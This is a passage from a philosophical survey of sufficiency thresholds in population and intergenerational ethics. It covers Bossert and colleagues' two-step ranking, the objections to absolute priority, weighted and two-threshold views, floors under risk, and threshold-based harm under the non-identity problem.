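Measuring shortfalls is harder when having enough depends on several things, such as health and education. Basili and colleagues divide each into a finite number of levels and count the steps from a person's levels to the nearest benchmark. If the benchmark is level 3 in both, someone at level 2 in health and level 1 in education is three steps short. Society can then minimise either the sum of people's distances or the largest distance, moving on to the next largest if there is a tie. They also suggest choosing the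 benchmarks by a procedure such as majority vote, and show that voters have no reason to misreport their views if each likes a standard less the further it is from their favourite. Future generations can't vote, so this procedure would let the present generation decide what counts as enough for them.

### Shortfalls first, then everything else

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, turn Crisp's idea into a complete ranking that also covers populations of different sizes. It uses two levels of welfare, the threshold θ and a critical level α, and a function g that converts a person's welfare into moral value. Below θ, g is strictly concave, so a unit of welfare is worth more to someone who is worse off. From θ upwards, g can be a straight line. To compare two outcomes, we take two steps:

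1. For each person below θ, calculate g(u) − δ, where u is the person's welfare and δ is a constant at least as high as any value g takes below θ. This is always negative. Add up the results, and if one outcome has a higher total, it is better, whatever happens above the threshold.
2. If these totals are equal, calculate g(u) − g(α) for each person at or above θ, and add up the results. The outcome with the higher total is better.

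For instance, if g below 10 is minus the square of the shortfall and δ is 0, B scores −36 in the first step and A scores 0, so A is better. Two people at 4 score −72, while one at 2 and one at 6 score −80. The total shortfall is 12 in both cases, but the more equal distribution ranks higher.

If δ is higher than it has to be, each person below the threshold adds a fixed penalty on top of their shortfall. If we use plain shortfalls for simplicity, the totals for the earlier pair, (12.5, 0, 20) and (7.5, 5, 20), are 10 and 7.5, so the second outcome is better without a penalty. But the second has one more person below the threshold, so any penalty above 2.5 reverses the ranking and allows the transfer from the worst-off person. As the penalty grows without limit, the first step approaches Frankfurt's headcount. Bossert and colleagues prove that only a penalty of zero guarantees that a transfer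 is an improvement whenever it takes the giver below the threshold and leaves the recipient no better off than the giver.

Unlike the headcount, this ranking satisfies strong Pareto. A gain that stays below the threshold or lifts someone over it raises the first total. A gain above the threshold raises the second total and leaves the first unchanged.

### Where the critical level can be

Sufficiency theorists had assumed, at least implicitly, that the threshold for having enough was also the critical level for adding lives. Bossert and colleagues let the two differ, but show that the critical level can't be below the threshold if the ranking satisfies strong Pareto and absolute priority.

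Suppose the threshold is 10 and the critical level is 5.

1. Start with one person at 4. Adding a second at 5 makes things neither better nor worse, so (4, 5) is as good as (4).
2. By strong Pareto, (4, 7) is better than (4, 5), and therefore better than (4).
3. Everyone in these outcomes is below the threshold. By absolute priority, the first remains better whatever we add above the threshold on either side. Add one person at 30 to (4, 7), and two people, at 20 and 30, to (4). Then (4, 7, 30) is better than (4, 20, 30).

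But the third result violates strong Pareto, since the second person has 20 instead of 7 and nobody else is affected. The same argument applies to any critical level below the threshold. If adding a person at 7 were good, absolute priority would give us a reason to keep someone at 7 who could have had 20.

Every additional person below the threshold makes the outcome worse. If the threshold is a welfare level of 10, adding someone at 9 is bad, even though that person has a life well worth living.

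### Avoiding both conclusions

Separating the threshold from the critical level makes it possible to avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion, which critical-level utilitarianism can't do. Theorem 4 of Bossert and colleagues states exactly when their rankings escape these conclusions, with neutral lives at 0:

- The ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion if and only if θ > 0 or g(α) > g(0).
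- It avoids the sadistic conclusion if and only if θ = 0, or θ < 0 and g(α) = g(0).
- It avoids both if and only if θ = 0 and g(α) > g(0).

Since α is never below θ, this gives six cases.

| Threshold θ | Critical level α | Avoids the repugnant conclusion | Avoids the sadistic conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | At or above θ | Yes | No |
| 0 | Above 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Below 0 | Above 0 | Yes | No |
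| Below 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Below 0 | Below 0 | No | No |

An example of the successful case has a threshold of 0 and a critical level of 10. Adding a hundred people at 5 is better than adding ten people at −30, because only the ten have a negative total in the first step. Ten billion people at 50 rank above any number of people at 1, because nobody in either population is below 0 and the people at 1 score negatively in the second step. The earlier theorem that complete rankings face one of the two conclusions doesn't apply to this ranking, because the theorem covers only rankings that compare populations of equal size by total welfare.

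This solution doesn't help someone who wanted a floor because of policy B. A threshold at 0 gives no reason to object to B, and the second step favours B by 14 if g is a straight line there. Most people who worry about what we leave to future generations want to do more than protect them from lives that aren't worth living.

If we raise the threshold to 10 to protect the third generation, the sadistic conclusion returns. If we simply add up shortfalls, for example, a hundred new people at 5 have a total shortfall of 500 and one new person at −30 has a shortfall of 40, so adding the one miserable person counts as less bad. With squared shortfalls, the miserable person contributes 1,600 and each person at 5 contributes 25, so adding 64 people at 5 is exactly as bad as adding the miserable person, and adding a hundred is worse. A steeper curve only increases the number of people at 5 needed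 to produce this result.

Critical-level utilitarianism with a level of 10 has the same problem, but good lives can make up for the addition. The hundred people at 5 score −500, and thirteen more people at 50 score 520. With absolute priority, no number of people at 50 can make up for it, so adding one person at 9 and ten billion people at 50 is worse than adding nobody.

If people below the threshold have absolute priority and every generation includes at least one of them, each extra generation makes the outcome worse, however well everyone else lives. Setting the threshold at 0 doesn't avoid this problem as long as every generation includes a life not worth living. Theorem 4 doesn't cover this problem, which seems at least as serious as the two conclusions it does cover. A defender could reply that the threshold should protect only people who will exist whatever we choose, but would then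 need another method for choices that affect how many people exist.

### Shortfalls that never stop

The ranking covers finite populations. We can extend it to an endless sequence of generations by comparing running totals of shortfalls, and considering welfare above the threshold only if those totals are equal from some generation onward. For simplicity, we treat each generation as one person and use plain shortfalls from a threshold of 10.

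Shortfalls can continue forever and still have a finite total. If one generation is 6 short of the threshold, the next is 3 short, the next 1.5 and so on, the total approaches 12. This future ranks above one in which a single generation is 13 short and everyone else has enough.

Suppose the sufficiency threshold is 10, and welfare stays at 9 for ever in one future and at 4 for ever in another. The total shortfall is infinite in both, but the first future still ranks higher when we compare running totals, because its shortfall grows by 1 per generation and the second's grows by 6. Counting the people below the threshold doesn't distinguish the two futures, because everyone is below it in both.

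The results are much less convincing when we compare a tiny endless shortfall with a terrible temporary one. Suppose every generation in one future has 9.99. In a second future, a million generations live at −100, and everyone after them has 50. The second future's total shortfall is 110 million. The first future's shortfall grows by 0.01 per generation, but after 11 billion generations it is larger, and it keeps growing. The future with a million generations of misery therefore ranks above the one where everyone just misses having enough.

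Discounting would make the endless total finite, but it would also give later shortfalls less weight than earlier ones. At 1 percent per period, a shortfall of 6 that occurs 100 periods from now counts for only about 2.2. Preventing it would still take priority over any gain above the threshold, but not over preventing a shortfall of 3 today.

### Maximising the sum above a floor

A simpler rule maximises total welfare subject to the constraint that nobody falls below θ. If the population is fixed and g is a straight line above θ, this rule and the two-step ranking choose the same policy whenever some available policy meets the constraint. In the first step, policies that meet the constraint score 0 and all others score less, so only those that meet it remain. The second step then picks the one with the largest total welfare.

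Suppose a third policy, D, gives (60, 25, 11). The totals are 90 for A, 96 for D and 104 for B. The constraint at 10 excludes B, and D has the higher total of the remaining two. In the two-step ranking, B ranks below both A and D in the first step because of its shortfall, and D ranks above A in the second. If g also curves above the threshold, the matching rule maximises the sum of transformed welfare instead of the total.

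The rules differ if no policy meets the constraint. The constraint then excludes every option, as in the earlier choice between B and (20, 20, 9), and leaves no sum to maximise, whereas the two-step ranking can still compare shortfalls. Bossert and colleagues see this as an obvious advantage of their approach. It is important for distant generations because nobody can guarantee that everyone will have enough.

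Under both rules, the ranking can change abruptly at the threshold. If B gave the third generation 10, it would beat A by 110 to 90. At 9.99, it loses. Cato and Chung object to such jumps because nobody can measure welfare precisely, and a small error shouldn't completely change our judgement of two nearly identical situations. Davies replied that an ethical view needs to be continuous only across everything that matters, which may include autonomy as well as welfare. Cato and Chung prove that requiring continuity in welfare alone is equivalent to requiring general continuity and assuming that only welfare matters. They conclude that Davies is really objecting to that assumption, and they deny that sufficiency views satisfy even general continuity. Their denial seems right for the ranking described here, because the two versions of B can differ only by a hundredth of a unit of welfare. While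 everyone stays below the threshold, though, the two-step ranking responds smoothly to gains and losses, whereas the headcount doesn't change.

### Experiments on choosing a floor

Floor constraints are popular with people who aren't philosophers. The best-known evidence comes from experiments by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, collected in their 1992 book *Choosing Justice*. Students in groups of five discussed four ways to distribute income: maximising the lowest income, maximising the average, maximising the average with a guaranteed floor, and maximising the average with a limit on the gap between highest and lowest. Each group tried to agree unanimously on one before its members knew which income they would receive. The experimenters then assigned the incomes at random and paid the participants accordingly.

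More than three-quarters of the groups chose to maximise average income with a floor, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income. Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa reported a similar preference among Polish students in 1991. Marco Faravelli's 2007 survey experiment gave less support to the idea of a single popular principle, because students' answers depended on the context in which the problem was described.

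The results support an income floor more than they support absolute priority in welfare. Groups that chose a floor also had to agree on its amount, so they could pick a lower one if they thought a high one would cost too much. Choosing a modest floor doesn't commit anyone to the view that a shortfall of 0.01 outweighs every possible gain above it. It also doesn't show what people would do if the floor could not be met.

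The results do not apply directly to future generations. Each participant might have ended up with the lowest income, so a floor was partly insurance. The present generation already knows its place in time, and it makes sacrifices to protect later generations without any chance of needing that protection itself. The experiments also fixed the number of people in each group, so they provide no evidence about whether a floor should count against creating people who would fall slightly below it.

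## Weighted priority, several thresholds and risk

The groups in those experiments could limit how much they would give up for their floor, but absolute priority sets no such limit. If policy B gives the first generation 1,000,000 instead of 60, B is now (1,000,000, 40, 4), and policy A, at (30, 30, 30), still ranks higher.

### The objection to absolute priority

B is a weak test of absolute priority, because a generation at 4 is well short of the threshold of 10. The objection is stronger when the shortfall is tiny:

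1. Under absolute priority, any improvement below the threshold outweighs every improvement above it.
2. So (30, 30, 10) is better than (1,000,000, 40, 9.99), and would be better even if billions of people gained as much as the first generation does.
3. But avoiding a loss of 0.01 can't be worth giving up gains so large or so widely shared.
4. So we should reject absolute priority.

The second step follows from the first, so a defender has to deny the third. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, treats the size of the gains and the number of people who gain as separate objections. With a threshold of 100, absolute priority ranks (100, 100) above (200, 99), even though the first person has 100 units less and the second only 1 more. It also ranks eleven people at 100 above ten people at 200 and one at 99, and the ranking would be the same if the ten were ten billion.

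Another of Knight's cases is harder to dismiss as a utilitarian complaint. Absolute priority ranks (300, 100, 100) above (200, 200, 99), although the first outcome is far more unequal and gives the second person only half as much. Caring about equality among people above the threshold doesn't change this ranking, because that concern applies only when shortfalls are equal. Knight also objects that absolute priority ignores whether people are responsible for their own shortfalls. This objection matters less for future generations, who don't choose the world they inherit.

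Crisp would reply that only nontrivial benefits have absolute priority, so a loss of 0.01 doesn't count. But then there must be a point at which a slightly larger benefit stops being trivial and suddenly outweighs everything above the threshold. Small losses also add up, as Widerquist (2010) argues against Crisp in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*. Suppose a million people are at 30, and each of many programmes raises one badly off person by 1 while lowering each of the million by 0.001. Absolute priority favours every programme, and after 20,000 of them the million people are at the threshold of 10, so the minimum has become their maximum. If there will always be someone in the future whom we could help in this way, the present generation has to keep giving up welfare until it reaches the threshold too.

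Defenders of absolute priority can appeal to a strong example from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Most people think we should rescue him however many are watching. Knight replies that the example is misleading, partly because we picture Jones as an individual and the viewers as an anonymous mass. Even if we trust the intuition, it is compatible with the third step of the objection, because it concerns a severe harm to one person and trivial losses to many, while the third step concerns a trivial loss to one person and large gains for many.

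### Three replies

Some theorists keep absolute priority. Timmer cites Edward Page's 2007 work as an example, and also lists Page among those who want to bring as many people as possible above the threshold. That goal has the familiar problems of a headcount. A defender can say that reaching the threshold is a morally significant change, or that deprivation is uniquely urgent. Either claim is plausible for someone at 4, but much less so for someone at 9.99, who is about as badly off as a person at 10.

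In *Risk-Averse Sufficientarianism*, Meyer and Stelzer (2018) instead give extra but finite weight to benefits below the threshold. On Timmer's account of their view, benefits above it also matter more the worse off the recipient is. For simplicity, suppose each unit below 10 counts w times and each unit above it counts once. In moving from A to B, the third generation loses 6 units below the threshold and 20 above it, while the others gain 40 units above it. A is therefore better if 6w is more than 20, which means w is above about 3.3. If the first generation has 1,000,000 under B, w has to be above 166,660 for A to be better, and for any finite w, large enough gains above the threshold make B better.

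The weight determines how large a gain above the threshold must be to outweigh a given loss below it. Knight shows that if the threshold is 100 and a unit below it counts 101 times as much as a unit above it, (100, 100) still ranks above (200, 99), by 20,200 to 20,199. At any weight below 100, the ranking reverses. Weighted views therefore need a reason for their particular weight, and Knight acknowledges that absolute priority has the advantage of not needing one.

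Timmer thinks a finite weight also concedes too much to people who are already very well off. If relieving one unit of deprivation is worth 100 and a unit for an affluent person is worth 1, then 101 affluent people gaining one unit each outweigh it. To avoid this, Timmer uses two thresholds. People below the deprivation threshold are deprived, and people at or above the affluence threshold can live an affluent life, though it could still be better. The view consists of two claims:

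- **Strong claim:** for any two generations, freedom from deprivation in one always outweighs providing affluence in the other.
- **Weak claim:** in every case of allocating goods between two generations that the strong claim doesn't cover, freedom from deprivation does not have absolute priority.

The weak claim leaves the weighing in those other cases open, and could include a concern for equality or for the worst off. Timmer's example sets the thresholds at 10 and 100 and compares one person in one generation with billions in another. It is better for the one person to be at 9 and the billions at 10,000 than for everybody to be at 10, because the billions rise all the way from the lower threshold to the upper one and beyond. It is better still for the one person to be at 10 and the billions at 100, because the billions then lose only affluence, meaning welfare above the upper threshold.

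| View | A or B? | A or B, if B gives the first generation 1,000,000? | Raise one person from 9 to 10, or billions from 100 to 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority below 10 | A | A | The one person |
| Weight of 101 below 10 | A | B | The billions |
| Timmer's thresholds at 10 and 100 | Depends on the weighting | Depends on the weighting, but gains above 100 can't tip it towards B | The one person |

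Timmer (2022), in *Weighted sufficientarianisms*, accepts that a minor gain for one deprived person would outweigh an extra year of excellent life for each of a billion affluent people. Timmer adds that such choices are unlikely, since if the upper threshold is $30 million, only about 295,450 people were above it in 2020. This reply is weak for future generations, because if growth continues for long enough, billions of people could be above any upper threshold we would choose today.

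### A chain of trade-offs

Timmer's claims are also difficult to combine. Take three outcomes for three people, with the thresholds still at 10 and 100:

- X is (10, 50, 200).
- Y is (9, 90, 200).
- Z is (9, 50, 10,000).

Suppose Y is better than X because the second person's gain of 40 outweighs the first person's loss of 1, and Z is better than Y because the third person's gain of 9,800 outweighs the second person's loss of 40. If "better than" is transitive, Z is better than X. But the second person has 50 in both X and Z, so moving from X to Z only makes the first person deprived and the third more affluent. The strong claim therefore implies that X is better than Z.

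Changing the numbers doesn't help if large enough gains can always justify each kind of trade-off. In the 2022 article, Timmer holds that large enough benefits in the middle range can outweigh deprivation, and that large enough benefits above the upper threshold can outweigh benefits in the middle range. But Timmer also holds that benefits above the upper threshold can never outweigh deprivation, and doesn't discuss the resulting inconsistency there or in the 2024 article.

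One possible answer starts from Timmer's suggestion that reasons to relieve deprivation may silence reasons to provide affluence. If X, Y and Z are all available, the first person's deprivation is at stake, so we ignore the third person's affluence and choose Y. If only Y and Z are available, the first person has 9 either way, so affluence counts and we choose Z. We can therefore choose from each set of options, but the ranking of Y and Z depends on whether X is available. A society facing the choices two at a time could go from X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z back to X, giving up a little at every step.

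A consistent ranking is possible if the total value of affluence has a limit. Suppose benefits smaller than one unit are trivial, as Timmer's use of Crisp's distinction would allow. Suppose also that each unit below 10 is worth 10 points, each unit from 10 to 100 is worth 1 point, and all welfare above 100, added across everyone, is worth at most 9 points. Moving from X to Y then loses 10 points and gains 40. Moving from Y to Z loses 40 and gains at most 9, so Y ranks first, X second and Z last. Affluence can still outweigh a loss of 5 units in the middle range. But no amount of affluence, for any number of people, can outweigh one person's fall from 60 to 50, even though that person isn't deprived, so the original objection applies again at a higher level of welfare.

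Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, proves a related impossibility. The proof uses two principles. One allows a sizeable gain for a poor person to outweigh a small loss to any number of rich people, and the other allows larger gains for enough people to outweigh a small loss to anyone. With some illustrative numbers, the proof works like this:

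1. Start with 21 people at 4 and 12,600 people at 200.
2. Raise each poor person in turn from 4 to 9, at a cost of 0.1 to every rich person each time. By the principle protecting the poor, none of these 21 changes makes things worse. The poor are now at 9 and the rich at 197.9.
3. Take 1 unit from a poor person and give 2 units to each of 100 rich people. By the principle about larger gains, this doesn't make things worse either. Repeat it six times for each poor person, with a different hundred beneficiaries every time.
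4. The poor end up at 3 and the rich at 199.9. Everyone is worse off than at the start, although no step made things worse.

(Sakamoto's stated version of the first principle protects only the worst-off person, but the proof applies it to people who are no longer the worst off.)

Timmer can reject the third step because it trades deprivation for affluence directly. But if the middle trades in the earlier chain are acceptable, they lead to the same result indirectly. Sakamoto proposes combining the total shortfall below a threshold with the population's average welfare. The proposal also requires gains to reach a large enough share of the population, rather than a fixed number of people, before they outweigh one person's small loss. Because shortfall is weighed against average welfare, offsetting a unit of it takes more gains above the threshold in a larger population. This is consistent,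 but it makes the weight of one person's deprivation depend on how many other people exist.

### Is the cut-off arbitrary?

Even a consistent threshold view has to set the threshold at some level of welfare. In *Enough for the Future*, Meyer and Roser discuss Richard Arneson's objection that any choice of level is arbitrary. If no level is special, they say, the better view seems to be that benefits matter gradually more the worse off the recipient is. They nevertheless defend absolute priority between generations, and suggest basing the threshold on the difference between needs and wishes, so that one person's needs come before another's wishes.

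*Basic Needs and Sufficiency* also defends needs, such as drinkable water, food and health care, as the basis for justice between generations. These are sensible priorities, but they don't set an exact threshold. Meyer and Roser say a need has special importance if the person would be badly off without it, so we already have to know where being badly off ends. Most needs also come in degrees. Knight points out that even Martha Nussbaum's central capabilities, such as living to a normal age, are things people can have more or less of.

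A sharp threshold in resources doesn't establish a sharp threshold in welfare. In Knight's example, a person needs 100 pills to be free of severe pain, and any further pills are only decorative. Utilitarians would also make sure the person gets the hundredth pill, because it does so much good. A threshold supports a welfare floor only if it matters even when the welfare gained just below it is no greater than that gained just above it.

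Each of the two thresholds needs its own justification. On Timmer's view, a person at 9 has absolute priority over a person at 101 but not over a person at 99, whose life is almost as good as that of the person at 101. Timmer accepts this as an unavoidable result of a view he considers otherwise better than its rivals. This defence depends on the view being otherwise better, and the chain of trade-offs weakens that claim.

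If we don't know where the threshold is, one option is to assign probabilities to its possible positions. Chambers and Ye suggest studying a random threshold and the expected number of people who reach it. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15, a person at 10 counts as half a person with enough, and the jump at 10 becomes a gradual rise from 5 to 15. We can also calculate expected shortfalls. The weight of a small benefit is then the probability that its recipient is below the threshold, which is 90 percent at a welfare of 6, 50 percent at 10 and 10 percent at 14. But if expected shortfalls still have absolute priority, the sharp line only moves to 15, and anyone at 14.99 has priority over everyone above 15.

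A steep, smooth weighting can give many of the same verdicts as a floor. For lives above the neutral level, suppose each person's score is −1/u², where u is their welfare. A then beats B however much the first generation gains, because raising a person from 30 can never add more than about 0.0011 to the total, while the third generation's fall from 30 to 4 subtracts about 0.0614. The number of people who gain still matters, however, and raising 56 people from 30 to 1,000,000 would outweigh that fall. So a smooth weighting can replace a floor for someone who objects to huge gains for a few people outweighing such a fall, but not for someone who thinks no number of gains could outweigh it.

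The choice of curve is also arbitrary, since −1/u² is no better justified than many similar formulas. But a small change in the curve usually changes how we value an outcome only slightly, whereas moving a threshold from 10 to 9.99 can decide whether a generation's claim outweighs everything else. This is a good reason to prefer the curve if we are unsure of the right answer.

### Floors under risk

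So far each policy has had a known outcome. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex-post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, note that theorists had not examined sufficiency views under risk, although risk is unavoidable in decisions about the distant future. Meyer and Stelzer point out that our actions impose risks on future people, though they don't necessarily harm them. Stelzer (2018), in *Climate Change Induced Risk Imposition*, finds a risk-averse sufficiency view promising but uses the example of spraying particles into the stratosphere to argue that the view creates its own problems.

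The obvious way to extend absolute priority to risk is to minimise the expected total shortfall before considering anything else, but welfare above the threshold would then hardly ever matter. Every real policy carries some risk that someone will fall below the threshold, and two policies almost never have exactly the same expected shortfall. Suppose the threshold is 10 and one policy gives everyone 30 for certain, while another gives everyone 60, except for a one-in-a-billion chance that one person ends up at 9.99. The second policy's expected shortfall is 0.01 divided by a billion, which is still more than zero, so the first policy ranks higher.

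#### Judging people's prospects

We could apply the threshold to each person's expected welfare instead. In the example, everyone's expected welfare is almost exactly 60, so nobody is below the threshold and we choose the better policy. This also explains a case Knight uses against absolute priority. Replacing a shabby airport terminal would make queues shorter and surroundings nicer for ten million passengers a year, but would probably cause a handful of serious injuries among construction workers. Most people would approve it. If each worker's prospects remain good, someone who applies the threshold to prospects can approve it and still give absolute priority to people whose prospects are bad.

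A policy can give everyone good prospects and still be certain to leave someone badly off. If a policy will leave one person in every thousand at 0 and the rest at 50, and nobody knows who will be unlucky, each person's expected welfare is 49.95. People who don't exist yet are always anonymous in this way, so a floor on prospects gives them little protection.

Applying the threshold to expected welfare can also lead to choices that are worse however things turn out. Suppose the threshold is 10 and a coin toss gives one of two people 20 and the other 0. Both have an expected welfare of 10, so neither prospect is below the threshold. The alternative gives both of them 9 for certain, so each is 1 short. Judged by expected welfare, the coin toss is better, but whichever way it lands, the total shortfall will be 10 instead of 2.

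#### Judging final outcomes

Adler and colleagues develop an approach that evaluates final outcomes. They base it on an axiom called prospect independence of the unconcerned, which extends to risky choices the idea that unaffected people shouldn't influence the ranking. Evaluating final outcomes gives the right answer about the coin toss because it counts the shortfall that will actually occur.

However, absolute priority applied to outcomes can reject a risk that everyone has good reason to take. Suppose the floor is 10, and each of a thousand people can have 11 for certain, or a 99.9 percent chance of 60 and a 0.1 percent chance of 9. The gamble raises everyone's expected welfare from 11 to almost 60. But it also raises the expected total shortfall from 0 to 1, so absolute priority forbids it. *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (2015) describes this as a general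 dilemma. Methods that judge prospects relax standard requirements of rationality, while methods that judge outcomes violate the Pareto principle for prospects.

The dilemma is no easier when our choices affect who will exist. *Universal social welfare orderings and risk* (2021) shows that in this case no ranking can satisfy minimal requirements of fairness, rationality and respect for people's preferences about their own prospects.

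Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities*, show that a few reasonable assumptions about uncertain incomes rule out both pure approaches and require something strictly between them. We could, for instance, average the shortfall in people's prospects with the expected shortfall in outcomes. The coin toss then scores 5, the certain 9s score 2, and giving 20 to a person we choose in advance scores 10. This order seems right, since a fair chance is worth something but less than avoiding the deprivation. But mixing the approaches doesn't stop a one-in-a-billion risk from overriding everything else, because the risk still adds a little to the average, and only a change to absolute priority can prevent this.

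#### Capping the probability

Another option is to forbid a policy only if its chance of breaching the floor is above some limit, such as 1 percent. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains that the limit has to be between zero and certainty, because forbidding any chance of a breach would rule out almost every action, while a ban on only certain breaches would almost never apply.

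But a limit in between creates a paradox. Suppose two policies each have an independent 0.9 percent chance of pushing someone below the floor. Each is permissible on its own, but together they carry a risk of about 1.8 percent, so adopting both is forbidden. This is a serious practical problem for future generations. If each of a hundred successive generations takes a 0.9 percent risk, the chance of at least one breach is about 60 percent, even though every generation has respected the limit.

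The result also depends on how we describe the risks. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses proposals to ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities, which would give absolutists the guidance they need. But if a policy could cause a breach in ten separate ways, each with a probability of 0.2 percent, someone who ignores each of them overlooks a total risk of nearly 2 percent.

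A simple cap on the chance of falling below the floor also ignores severity. A cap of 1 percent permits a 0.9 percent chance that an entire generation will live at −100, but forbids a 1.1 percent chance that one person will live at 9.99, just below the floor. If the cap applies to the chance that anyone falls below the floor, probably no policy for billions of people will satisfy it. If it applies to each person separately, a 1 percent cap could allow 100 million people in a population of ten billion to fall below the floor.

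#### Limiting the value of gains above the floor

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutists can answer these criticisms with ordinary expected utility theory. One way to try this is to limit the total value of gains above the floor, like the limit on affluence that made Timmer's trade-offs consistent. Let a shortfall of 1 count as a loss of 1 point, and let all gains above the floor together be worth at most 0.01 points. No gain can then justify a shortfall of 1 that is sure to happen. But a one-in-a-billion chance of that shortfall is an expected loss of only a billionth of a point, which a large benefit for everyone can easily outweigh.

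This also avoids Huemer's paradox. Suppose each of two policies has a 0.9 percent chance of causing a shortfall of 1 and would bring gains worth 0.0095 points on its own. Either policy is worth adopting alone, since its gains exceed its expected loss of 0.009. Together, the policies have an expected loss of 0.018 and bring gains of at most 0.01, so after adopting one we should reject the other. Under a simple cap, we would judge each policy without considering what we have already gained or risked.

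The proposal gives up absolute priority for very small shortfalls, since a person at 9.999 lowers the total by only 0.001 points. This is an advantage, given the objection to absolute priority. The limit on gains is harder to accept. Raising billions of people from 11 to 60 can never add more than 0.01 points, so it can't outweigh one person's certain fall from 10 to 9.98.

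## Floors as a standard of harm to future people

Someone who falls from 10 to 9.98 is worse off. It is less clear that policy B makes the people who live at 4 under it worse off, because different people might have been born under policy A. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It doesn't affect a floor used to rank outcomes, because the ranking depends only on welfare levels. But it threatens the most natural explanation of what is wrong with B, which is that B harms the third generation. Some philosophers try to save that explanation by using a floor to define harm.

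### Who exists after depletion

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a community that can either conserve or deplete certain resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries. After that, life may be much worse, though still well worth living.

The choice also affects who will be alive by then. If your parents had conceived a few months earlier or later, the child would have grown from a different egg and sperm and would not have been you. A resource policy changes people's jobs, whom they meet and when they have children. Parfit says that even closing down television an hour early, during the British miners' strike of 1974, affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. These effects spread, so after two centuries there is probably nobody alive who would also have been born under the other policy.

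On the ordinary notion of harm, an action harms you only if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been. People living after depletion would not have existed without it, and their lives are worth living, so depletion harms none of them. Parfit contrasts this with a lazy technician who doesn't check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later. Checking the tank would not have changed who was born, so the technician does harm the people who are injured. It is hard to believe that a whole community does no harm just because its decision also changed who was born.

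"The third generation" has 4 under B and 30 under A, but the phrase refers to different people in the two cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, Parfit thought no familiar moral principle leads from such a claim to the conclusion that someone acted wrongly.

### Meyer and Roser's argument

Meyer and Roser respond with a second notion of harm. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

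1. A policy violates future people's rights to welfare only if it harms them.
2. If people owe their existence to a policy and their lives are worth living, the policy doesn't make them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. But a policy also harms people if it causes their lives to be below a set threshold. To find this kind of harm, we don't have to compare their lives with any other lives they could have had.
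4. The threshold should be the level at which people have enough.
5. So a policy can harm future people, and violate their rights, by leaving them without enough, even if they would never have existed without it.

If the threshold is 10, policy A harms nobody, and policy B harms the people who live at 4 because they are worse off than they ought to be, even if they could not have been better off. Timmer notes that this reason for a sufficiency threshold applies only between generations, since our choices don't determine which of our contemporaries exist.

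The argument assumes that injustice requires harm. *On Axel Gosseries's What Is Intergenerational Justice?* (Unruh 2024) explains that Gosseries rejects this assumption. He thinks justice concerns how benefits and burdens are distributed, so depletion can be unjust without harming anyone. Unruh replies that the problem returns in another form. Suppose one risky policy endangers people who will exist whatever we do, and another endangers distant people who exist only because of it. Both may be unjust, but only the first also does harm, so the objection to it is stronger. That would give distant people less protection, and might even justify discounting their welfare. A notion of harm that covers both groups would avoid this.

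Critics also doubt that being below a threshold is a harm if there was no better alternative for that person. A surgeon who saves your sight but scars your face has not made you worse off overall, and likewise a person at 4 has a life worth living despite its hardships. Parfit replies that the surgeon gives you a benefit that makes up for the scar, whereas it is unclear whether being brought into existence is a benefit at all. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin goes further, arguing that if someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head, you have been harmed even if the gold more than makes up for the injury. These examples make it plausible that harm doesn't require being worse off overall, but they involve specific injuries, and it takes a further argument to show that a low level of welfare is itself a harm.

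### Why the threshold should be sufficiency

Meyer and Roser defend the fourth premise by ruling out thresholds based on equality or on priority for the worse off. If the threshold were the average welfare of a person's own generation, a future where everyone has a welfare level of 2 would harm nobody. If it were the present generation's welfare, a society at level 6 would have no duty to save so that its descendants could reach 10.

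They reject a threshold based on priority because it could demand too much of people alive now. There may be a vast number of future people, so tiny gains to each of them can outweigh a large loss today. If we add up square roots of welfare, for example, lowering one living person's welfare from 30 to 9 is worthwhile if it raises the welfare of about 3,100 future people from 40 to 40.01.

This is a good reason not to define harm by what a priority view requires, but a weaker reason for sufficiency, because a threshold might be based on something else, such as a fair share of inherited resources. Equality and priority could also still matter above the threshold.

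Meyer and Roser give three further reasons for a sufficiency standard between generations:

- **Institutions.** Future people can't speak up for their interests or punish us for ignoring them. Enforcing equality with them would take something like a world welfare state, with powers that could threaten everyone's liberty.
- **Knowledge.** We can't predict future technologies or how people will choose to live, so beyond basic needs we can't tell how well off they will be.
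- **Relationships.** Inequality within a society lets the rich dominate the poor and can cause envy. Making generations more equal wouldn't prevent either, because people who never live at the same time don't interact or share a government.

The argument about knowledge is the strongest, because it explains why a low absolute standard is easier to apply than a comparison of whole lives. The argument about institutions is less convincing, since Meyer and Roser acknowledge that even a modest duty to distant generations might need stable worldwide institutions.

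Lukas Meyer and Thomas Pölzler, in *Basic Needs and Sufficiency*, specify the standard by arguing that we should enable future generations to meet their basic needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains why this fits the threshold notion of harm. Someone who can't meet a basic need suffers severe damage because of lasting facts about human beings, not personal tastes. Going without food leads to apathy, organ damage or death, whatever a person's nationality or religion. We can recognise this damage without asking what other life the person might have had, and it explains why low welfare can count as an injury.

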